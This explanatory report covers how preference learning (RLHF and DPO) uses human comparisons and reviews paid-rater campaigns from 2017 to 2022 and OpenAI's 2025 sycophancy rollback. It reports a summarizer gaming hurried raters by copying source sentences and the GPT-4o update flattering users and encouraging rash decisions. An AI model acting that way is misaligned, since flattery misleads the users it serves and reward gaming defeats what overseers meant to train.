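# Crowdsourced Human Comparisons as the Practical Setting for Preference Learning

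## Comparisons, raters and three ways to collect them

Preference learning trains AI systems on human judgments of their outputs. A rater (also called a labeler, annotator, contractor or crowdworker in papers) looks at two outputs for the same prompt or task and says which is better. This judgment is called a comparison. The developer gathers many comparisons and adjusts the system to produce more of what raters preferred. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a good summary. The developers of the well-known chat assistants have all used some version of it.

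A developer can get comparisons from a closed set that somebody else has labelled, from people paid to answer new questions, or from the choices of people who use the product. Much of the research on how to gather comparisons assumes paid raters who answer on request. Whether that assumption is justified depends on what a comparison is, how training uses it, and how paying raters differs from the other two methods.

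### Why people compare and do not score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example of a prompt with two answers. The user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. Answer B acknowledges the stress, then suggests doing one practice run and choosing the one or two points the audience should remember.

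Suppose ten people score two answers, A and B, from 1 to 10. Their scores will mix the quality of the answers with each person's scoring habits. One rater may never go above 7 and another may rarely go below it, even if both agree that B is better. If raters only have to choose the better answer, those habits mostly cancel out, because whatever a rater adds to every score applies to both answers. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a statistical paper, lists among the advantages of comparisons that they avoid the calibration problems of raters who are generous or stingy, or whose standards change as they go.

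One argument for collecting scores instead is that a score on a scale of 100 values carries more information than a choice between two items, which is a single bit. Scores can also be sorted to produce comparisons, but the reverse is not possible. Scores would therefore do at least as well if people scored as reliably as they compare. But *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which individual scores were often much noisier than individual comparisons. The 2015 paper shows that, for an equal number of answers of each kind, comparisons give the smaller worst-case error once their noise is far enough below that of scores. This threshold does not depend on the number of items or answers. The choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind of answer is for the given raters and task, which has to be measured.

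*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. It used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Simulated robots and Atari-playing programs were trained on people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. In a separate test, a program replaced the human and provided either comparisons or the true total reward of each clip. Learning from comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, but neither approach was consistently better on the Atari games. Because the scores were exact, human inconsistency can't explain the robot result. Christiano and colleagues think the likely cause is that rewards varied a lot in scale, which makes them hard to predict as numbers.

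Comparisons are also easier for people to provide than demonstrations. A person can tell which of two attempts by a simulated one-legged robot looks more like a backflip, even if they would struggle to show the robot how to do one. Christiano and colleagues taught the robot a sequence of backflips in less than an hour with 900 queries, each consisting of one pair sent to a rater.

In practice, comparing and scoring overlap somewhat. Lambert describes interfaces that ask how strongly the rater prefers one answer, either on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or on an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers have often discarded the strength of the preference before training and kept only which answer the rater chose. The preferred answer need not be good. If both answers are wrong, the rater picks the less wrong one, and the model can still learn from that choice.

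### From comparisons to a score

To train on comparisons, a developer needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

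The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If answer B scores 2 and answer A scores 1, the gap is 1 and raters pick B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

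Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% probability as any other pair one point apart, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an output and returns an estimate of this hidden score. For text, developers often build it from the language model itself, with one extra layer that produces a single number. Write $y_w$ for the output that the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the one the rater rejected. Fitting the reward model means minimising

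$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over all the comparisons collected. Suppose the network currently puts B ahead of A by 1. If the rater did choose B, that comparison adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the rater chose A, it adds about 1.31. Training nudges the scores to make the total smaller, and confident mistakes cost the most.

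The formula implies that errors vanish as the gap grows, but a tired rater can press the wrong button even on an easy pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however large the gap. Disagreement between raters is a harder problem, because a single score can't distinguish it from individual uncertainty. If 73 raters in 100 always prefer the gentle answer and 27 always prefer the blunt one, the fitted gap is 1, the same as if every rater chose the gentle answer 73% of the time.

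### From a score to a trained model

The policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, samples pairs of answers from it, collects comparisons and fits a reward model. The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. The quantity to maximise is

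$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from that model, with $\beta$ setting its strength. The penalty matters because the reward model has learned only from outputs similar to those that raters saw. Its scores for other outputs are guesses, and a policy trained to maximize them can produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

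Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known fact about the objective above: its best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term would be very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers, and since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap, it cancels. What remains is the reward-model loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores:

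$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 1 means that the policy has raised the odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Over an answer of 200 tokens, the word-pieces in which a language model writes, a rise of only about 5% per token is enough to produce this factor. The developer needs only labelled pairs, with no reinforcement learning or sampling during training.

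### Three settings

RLHF and DPO thus both take a list of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected output. The methods for collecting this list differ, but neither formula depends on which one was used.

| | Fixed dataset | Paid crowd | Live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | People who labelled the data earlier | Raters hired through a platform or vendor | People using a product for their own ends |
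| Who picks the pairs | Whoever built the dataset | The developer | The user brings the prompt, the developer chooses the outputs |
| What one more answer costs | Not available at any price | A fee or wage, and the wait | No fee, but a user may get a worse output |
| Can the learner ask more? | No | Yes, until the budget runs out | Yes, as long as users keep answering |

Many researchers have a fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues describe the ideal procedure as sampling fresh answers and having people label them, but add that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. The answers in a reused dataset may come from a model that the developer doesn't have, in which case Rafailov and colleagues first train a stand-in on the preferred answers and use that as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The developer also can't control coverage, the extent to which the labelled outputs include the kinds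 that the best policy would produce.

Developers who use a paid crowd decide what to ask. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to judge each pair. New pairs kept arriving as the policy changed, so a contractor's next question could depend on what the system had just learned to do. Developers can also choose what to ask live users, but within limits. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked which is better, but that user came with a question and wants a decent reply, so both answers need to be decent.

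These three categories describe a developer's position at the time of training, and data can move from one to another. A company's paid comparisons become a fixed dataset for everyone else once it publishes them. The training method doesn't determine the category either, since DPO can use fresh comparisons as easily as old ones.

### What "crowdsourcing" covers

Papers often call the paid setting crowdsourcing, a word that covers quite different arrangements. In older work it usually means an open market where people pick up small jobs for small payments. *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013) names Amazon Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower as the usual platforms and cites majority voting as a good way to get quality work from them. *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* (2016) describes a large pool of diverse, inexpensive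 annotators, some of whom need an incentive to make an effort.

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), workers may misreport their preferences to gain reputation or payment, so the platform gives more weight to workers whose reports prove accurate. It can check accuracy because it later observes a physical state of the world, but no such observation will show which answer is kinder to a nervous speaker.

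At the other end, Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular language models, following detailed instructions that the buyer and vendor agree on beforehand. He also calls these workers "professional crowd-workers". The contractors in the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues were a crowd only in a loose sense, since the researchers thank four of them by name. Yet *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites that work as an example of crowdsourcing.

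The whole range is much the same for the learning algorithm, because the developer picks the pairs, pays for the answers and can order more. But the type of rater probably matters a great deal for the quality of the answers. A stranger on an open market may be guessing, while a vendor's trained staff may be reproducing the instruction document. This report uses "paid crowd" for the full range, though results from one end need not hold at the other.

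### The claim and its two readings

Liu and colleagues ran most of their experiments in the paid setting because, as they explain in an appendix, "crowdsourcing seems a major scenario for most practitioners". They give no count or citation for this modest claim. Many researchers assume a stronger version, that the paid crowd is the main practical setting for preference learning, and this is the version worth testing.

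That can be read as a claim that most developers who train on comparisons get them from paid raters. There are too few collection records to settle whether this is true. Lambert's remark about professional workforces supports it, but he also says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many new teams skip human data altogether. Rafailov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that learning from human preferences typically uses a fixed batch. The two papers may describe different groups, since a laboratory that buys labels and a university group that downloads them will disagree about what is typical.

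The other reading is that anyone designing a method for choosing queries should assume a paid crowd, regardless of how common paid crowds are. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a line of work that makes this assumption, in which the learner selects comparisons for human annotators under a limited budget. Liu and colleagues point out that showing a paid rater a poor answer does no harm if the rater's reply is informative, whereas for live users the quality of every answer matters. A developer using a paid crowd therefore cares about final-policy regret (how far the delivered model falls short of the best possible one), while a developer learning from live users cares about cumulative regret (the total shortfall of all the answers shown during learning).

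Either reading can be true without the other. Paid raters could be the most common source and still fit the algorithms badly. Lambert describes vendors who deliver in weekly batches on schedules fixed weeks ahead, which is little use to a method that uses each label to choose the next pair. Or paid raters could become rare while the design assumption stays sound, because an AI model that labels comparisons also costs something per query, and showing it a bad answer does no harm. Liu and colleagues already used AI models in place of raters in their experiments, with a reward model in most runs and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, in the rest. Their results are therefore evidence about how to choose queries under a budget, but not about who does the labelling in practice.

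## The record: how developers collected comparisons from paid raters

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic ran five campaigns with paid raters and described them in enough detail to reconstruct. Their papers cover who the raters were, how many answers they gave, where the pairs came from and how often the model changed during collection. In the two earliest campaigns, raters answered questions while the model was still training. OpenAI's researchers then switched to buying answers in large batches. Their reasons matter to anyone designing a method for choosing questions, because some methods need each answer before they can pick the next question.

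### Questions sent while the model trained

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare pairs of clips. The contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet and entered their answers on a web page with the arrow keys. They pressed left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie and down for "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that a contractor couldn't judge. Contractors had to play an Atari game for five minutes before labelling it, because a clip of a second or two is hard to follow for somebody who has never seen the game.

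People answered 700 questions for each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours per experiment. Because time was short, one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks instead of contractors. The researchers also gave all the feedback for the new behaviours, including the backflip, which is probably the paper's most famous result.

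An algorithm picked the pairs using three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the answers so far. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict which clip would win, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, a pair would score high if the models gave the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, but low if all three gave it 50%, even though each prediction would then be as uncertain as possible. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be.

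Acting, asking and fitting ran side by side. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start. After that the rate of new questions fell in proportion to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000},$$

where $T$ is the number of frames of training so far. The rate halves by two million frames and is down to a quarter by six million. This gave the policy a usable reward model early on but saved some answers for behaviour that it would only learn later.

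The contractors didn't keep to this curve. One strayed from the usual schedule, which made the one-legged robot's progress visibly uneven. In the Atari games, training on human answers often worked slightly worse than training on simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues listed uneven labelling as one possible cause, since answers given in a burst all concern what the policy is doing at that moment.

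Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues extended the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book in a particular style, either with a positive tone or with vivid physical detail. The other two were summarizing news articles and Reddit posts. The raters were freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers gave the company written instructions and about 100 examples they had labelled themselves.

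Each question showed four outputs, and the rater picked the best. Reading the prompt takes most of the effort when the text is long, so it makes sense to get more than one comparison out of each reading. The reward model then needs a version of Bradley-Terry for four outputs, in which the chance of picking output $b$ is

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)} + e^{r(x,y_3)}}.$$

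If one of four outputs scores 2 and the others score 1, the predicted chance of picking the better one is 48%, compared with 25% for a blind guess. The pick settles three of the six possible pairs, because the winner beats each of the others, but it leaves the order of the other three outputs unknown.

Ziegler and colleagues also planned the flow of answers with a formula. Over a run of two million training outputs, the number of labels they wanted before output $n$ was

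$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right),$$

where $N_0$ is the number of labels at the start and $N$ the number at the end. Halfway through the run, raters should have supplied three quarters of the labels still to come at the start. If they fell behind, training paused until they caught up. To keep them busy, the system made sure that at least 1,000 questions were always waiting, so a rater might be judging outputs from a policy slightly older than the current one.

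The researchers fitted a reward model before the run and refitted it 19 times during it, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. The largest summarization runs used 60,000 labels, or at most about 3,000 new labels per reward model on average. The style tasks needed far fewer labels, and performance was similar with 5,000 and 20,000. The researchers sampled the four outputs in each question at random from the policy and did not try to find the most informative questions.

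### Why Ziegler and colleagues gave up label-by-label collection

Ziegler and colleagues also trained models only on labels gathered before training, for outputs of the original GPT-2. For the style tasks, this worked as well as collecting fresh labels during training, but for the summaries, fresh labels seemed to help. When both models had 60,000 labels, a majority of three raters preferred the one with fresh labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) These figures are noisy, because runs vary a good deal and repeating them with human raters is expensive. The Reddit model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by noise.

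Still, the researchers concluded that the best summaries required fresh data, and that collecting it label by label was a bad method. In label-by-label collection, each label concerns an up-to-date policy that has already learned from almost all the earlier labels.

Software was part of the trouble, because developers had to gather labels, fit the reward model and train the policy in one distributed system. This was much more complicated than three separate programs and slowed development, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.

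The learning itself was also harder to debug, because nobody could change one component while keeping the rest fixed. When something went wrong, the researchers often switched to saved labels, for instance to train a reward model on its own, and switched back once they had found the fault.

Quality control suffered most. Scale first taught the task to a few trusted raters and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these test questions in with the real ones and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the test questions all contained outputs of the original GPT-2, so they began to stand out from the real ones as the policy changed during training. A freelancer who noticed could answer the test questions carefully and rush the rest.

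The speed of the loop made this worse, because the reward model might already have learned from a poor rater's answers by the time Scale identified that person. Scale put a lot of work into adapting its checks, but quality was still hard to maintain over long periods, and the researchers often noticed a decline only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after.

The instructions for the summarization task told raters to penalize inaccurate summaries and did not mention copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copying is quick, so a rater in a hurry could use it as a shortcut for judging accuracy. The trained model learned to copy whole sentences from its source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries. Raters preferred its output to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time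 on Reddit and 84% of the time on news. This worried the researchers more than it pleased them, because the raters were rewarding something other than what they had wanted. They blamed the online setting for their failure to notice and correct the mismatch.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the problem came from the raters' speed. Scale collected the labels for the comparison runs under the same fast-turnaround arrangement, because the researchers at first believed they would need it throughout.

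In another episode, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward, so the system trained the model to write whatever raters liked least. The researchers had instructed raters to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop training, similar to the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop the assembly line.

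They proposed batched collection for future work. Researchers would sample outputs from the starting model, send them all to raters, and fit a reward model to the answers. They would then freeze the reward model and train the policy against it. After that, they would sample a new batch from the trained policy and repeat the process, refitting the reward model on everything collected so far. Each batch can take as long as careful checking requires, and a researcher can rework one component without changing the others.

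Developers can still use active selection when they collect comparisons in batches. Ziegler and colleagues pointed out that the reward model is an ordinary supervised learner, so a developer could sample a large pool of outputs from the policy and use any existing method for choosing a whole batch of items to label. However, the developer cannot choose a question based on the answer to the previous one in the same batch.

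### Large batches and trained staff

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put this into practice at OpenAI a year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They called their method "offline", which is misleading because Ziegler and colleagues had used the word for training only on labels of the original model's outputs, whereas Stiennon and colleagues kept collecting new labels between training runs, including for outputs of newly trained policies.

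The researchers also took over managing the raters, whom they recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. They first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them and wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, where for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep raters who were too slow or too rarely agreed with them.

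The rest earned an hourly wage, regardless of how many pairs they compared. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss difficult cases by video call, so "crowd" is a poor description of them. Before seeing the Reddit post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The rater then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The work took raters thousands of hours and produced 64,832 comparisons.

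The researchers controlled raters' answers much more tightly than the choice of summaries to compare. Each batch mixed summaries from models trained only on human-written summaries, policies trained against earlier reward models, and Reddit users summarizing their own posts. Some came from a shortcut called best-of-N, in which a model writes N summaries and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. N ranged from 8 to 512. Stiennon and colleagues admitted that they "didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from" and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

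Their appendix lists the number of labels for each combination of sources, which makes it possible to reconstruct the rounds. The counts add up to about 10,800 comparisons for the first reward model, 41,900 for the second, 47,100 for the third and 64,700 for the last. More than half of the final set involved only the first two supervised models and the Reddit users' own summaries. Although the developers kept collecting new labels, fewer than a quarter of the comparisons included an output from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most of this on-policy data came in the last round.

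Raters' standards can change during a project that runs for months, so in most batches Stiennon and colleagues included pairs that compared a summary from the same supervised model with one written by a Reddit user. They tracked how often raters preferred each kind, and the rate stayed roughly constant. They usually collected only one answer per pair so that they could cover as many pairs as possible, but they used a shared pool of questions to check each rater against the others.

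The questions for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had to cover far more than summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, as they report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Applicants took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized harmful outputs. The researchers kept the team small so they could more easily stay in close contact with people who did the task full-time.

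Most of the prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page where people could try OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that it might use their data for training. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from any one user, removed personal information, and excluded data from customers who had built the models into working products. So users supplied the prompts and paid contractors judged the answers, an arrangement that falls between two of the three settings. Ouyang and colleagues noted the drawback that a contractor reading a stranger's prompt has to guess what that person wanted.

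Contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of $K$ outputs gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four outputs give 6 and nine give 36. The reward model had 33,000 training prompts, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

These pairs provide less evidence than the same number of separate questions, because all the pairs from one ranking share the same prompt, outputs and rater. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, since it was trained on each output up to eight times. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The amount of evidence in sixty thousand comparisons therefore depends on how many prompts they came from.

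The procedure could be repeated, with raters comparing outputs from the latest policy and the policy learning from their new judgments. In practice, most comparisons were of outputs from supervised models trained on contractors' demonstrations, and only some were of outputs from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Conversations and weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a campaign at Anthropic that was closer to crowdsourcing in the older sense. About 80% of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster, but Anthropic could more readily encourage very careful work on Upwork, where it was easy to pay by the hour.

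Anthropic invited workers based in the United States who held the platform's "master" qualification, but when the researchers reviewed them, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers looked at how well these people wrote and how varied their conversations were, because they guessed that good writers would also be good judges. They kept a list of the workers they liked and stayed in touch with them by email and chat. They did not select workers for agreement with the researchers or with each other, which was nearly the opposite of OpenAI's earlier approach with its summary raters.

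Workers wrote their own prompts. A worker opened a conversation with the model, asked for help with any task that could be done in text, and chose between two replies. The chosen reply became part of the conversation, the worker wrote the next message, and two more replies appeared. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest possible preference.

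Other workers did red-teaming, in which they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and then chose the more harmful of two replies. These conversations got steadily worse by design, which let workers explore how badly the model could behave. But the data contained few examples of a model recovering from a bad turn, and Bai and colleagues came to think that this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers choose the better reply instead.

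The models that wrote the replies changed in three stages. In the first, workers talked to a 52-billion-parameter language model that had not yet learned from any comparisons, and produced 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmfulness. In the second, the same kind of model wrote several replies, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the first stage's comparisons chose which to show. This stage added 52,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmfulness. Generating so many replies slowed the conversations down, and Anthropic raised the pay after workers complained.

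In the last stage, workers talked to policies trained by reinforcement learning so that they could judge better replies than the early models could write. Anthropic replaced these policies about once a week for some five weeks. The stage added 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness and none on harmfulness, for a total of about 162,000. Bai and colleagues call this process "online" training, but weekly updates are much closer to the batches that Ziegler and colleagues recommended than to the label-by-label loop they abandoned. Workers preferred the resulting models, although the workforce had also changed over the project and had probably become better at the task.

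Here is how the five campaigns compare.

| Campaign | Raters | Answers | Who chose the pairs, and how | How often the model changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors; the researchers for some tasks | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | An algorithm, by disagreement among three reward models | Continuously |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Freelancers through Scale AI | From 5,000 for a style task to 60,000 for a summary task, each a choice among four | Random samples from the current policy | Policy continuously; 19 refits of the reward model per run |
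| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Trained raters from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 64,832 comparisons | The researchers, from a changing mix of models | Four rounds of reward models |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 screened contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Rankings of 4 to 9 outputs for 33,000 prompts | Mostly customers' prompts, with outputs mostly from supervised models | Seldom; some outputs came from later policies |
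| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | About 162,000 comparisons | Workers wrote the prompts; the researchers chose which models replied | Three stages, the last with roughly weekly updates |

Only the 2017 developers chose comparisons by how much they expected to learn from them. The other four campaigns used random samples, or outputs that a reward model had picked for their quality, as in best-of-N sampling. A pair of excellent replies may improve the reward model less than a pair whose winner it can't predict. Developers could have used active selection with paid raters in all five campaigns, but they mostly used their control to decide which models to sample, which raters to keep and what instructions to give.

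### After 2022

Meta also collected comparisons weekly for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. Its 14 batches contained more than a million comparisons, at least six times as many as Anthropic had reported a year earlier. Lambert's textbook leaves open how much of the preference data used in 2026 still comes from people.

The older campaigns are good evidence that using paid raters was workable and that large developers relied on them, but much weaker evidence of how common the practice was, let alone how common it is now. The five papers also share authors. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four that involve OpenAI, and Dario Amodei co-wrote three of those and the Anthropic paper. One group of colleagues carried the method from project to project and from one company to another, so the papers are not five independent discoveries of it.

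Companies made some of their comparison data public. Stiennon and colleagues published their comparisons, and Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness data and encouraged others to release theirs.

### Why developers paid for answers

Stiennon and colleagues gave the most practical reason for hiring raters. They wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, but they could not make tens of thousands of comparisons themselves. On this view, the raters stood in for the researchers, which explains why the researchers trained them, gave them feedback and constantly checked whether the two groups agreed.

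This gave developers control over the instructions. In the 2017 campaign, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot called Ant was standing upright, and only then to consider its speed. Users with their own purposes would have had no reason to apply this rule. The robot learned considerably better from the contractors' answers than from simulated answers based on the task's true score. That score also included a bonus for staying upright, but the contractors' version of it was more useful.

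Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large, varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked one. Ouyang and colleagues treated the influence of instructions partly as a limitation, since a model trained this way reflects the preferences of the researchers who wrote the instructions as well as those of the contractors.

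The lack of users before launch is partly documented. When Ouyang and colleagues began, people rarely sent GPT-3 the kind of plain instructions that InstructGPT was meant to follow, because GPT-3 handled them poorly. The researchers therefore asked contractors to invent prompts, some from scratch and some based on what applicants on OpenAI's waiting list had said they wanted to do. Once an early model existed, customers supplied most of the prompts. It is a fairly safe inference that the same problem affects any new kind of product, because users can't compare the outputs of a system that nobody uses yet. This reason for paying raters gets weaker after launch, and a company with millions of users needs other reasons to keep paying them.

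Developers may have chosen paid raters over users partly because paid raters can be asked to look at bad outputs. The clearest case is Anthropic's red-teamers, whose job was to draw out harmful replies and steer towards the worse one. No company could ask its customers to do that in ordinary use. Ranking nine answers to a single prompt would also annoy a user who wanted one good answer. The papers describe these practices but don't give them as the reason for choosing paid raters, so this is also an inference. Bad outputs can still harm paid raters. Bai and colleagues warned workers that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

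Finally, a developer can order answers by a particular date. This too is mostly inferred from how the campaigns ran, although Bai and colleagues mention the speed of Mechanical Turk workers as an advantage. Planning labels with a formula, as Ziegler and colleagues did, makes sense only if somebody has promised to supply them, and so does producing a new model every week. But the two earliest campaigns show that a developer who could count on several thousand answers by the end of the week could not count on a careful answer before the next training step. Contractors in 2017 labelled in bursts, and in 2019 the training program had to be ready to stop and wait for raters.

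## Deployed alternatives: live users, public voting and AI labels

A company with millions of users can collect the judgments they already make about its outputs instead of waiting for contractors. Other developers get judgments from volunteers on a public website or from AI models, or they replace judgments with a program that checks the answer. All of these methods were in use by 2025. How much they weaken the claim that paid raters are the usual source depends partly on whether developers train on the judgments or only test with them, and companies are often vague about that.

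### Ratings and choices in ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues took ChatGPT's side-by-side questions as their example of learning from live users, but OpenAI has documented using those choices for testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users before release and looks at their side-by-side choices, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and product use. The post describes thumbs ratings, but not side-by-side choices, as a training signal.

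A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one output on a two-point scale instead of comparing two outputs. The ratings therefore depend on how generous or stingy each user is, a problem that comparisons avoid, and they come only from users who choose to click. However, they are free, and the pool of potential raters is large, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

That month OpenAI had to withdraw a model trained partly on these ratings. It had released the model, an update to ChatGPT's then default GPT-4o, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of candour. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before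 every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably made the sycophancy worse, because it can favour agreeable answers.

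The arithmetic behind this is simple. If training adds up several reward signals $r_i$ with weights $w_i$, the model learns to maximise

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y).$$

Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 2 points higher. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.) With a weight of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on user ratings, the frank answer leads by $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2, and training favours the flattering answer even though the primary signal's scores are the same.

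OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. User ratings are therefore a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed. It is also unclear how new the signal was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note from 29 April, says the company generally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, whereas the later account calls them an addition in this update.

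OpenAI's tests before release also failed to catch the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those that decided a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Testing on users was a poor safeguard against this fault, since people who enjoy flattery when they rate an answer will probably also enjoy it when they try a new model.

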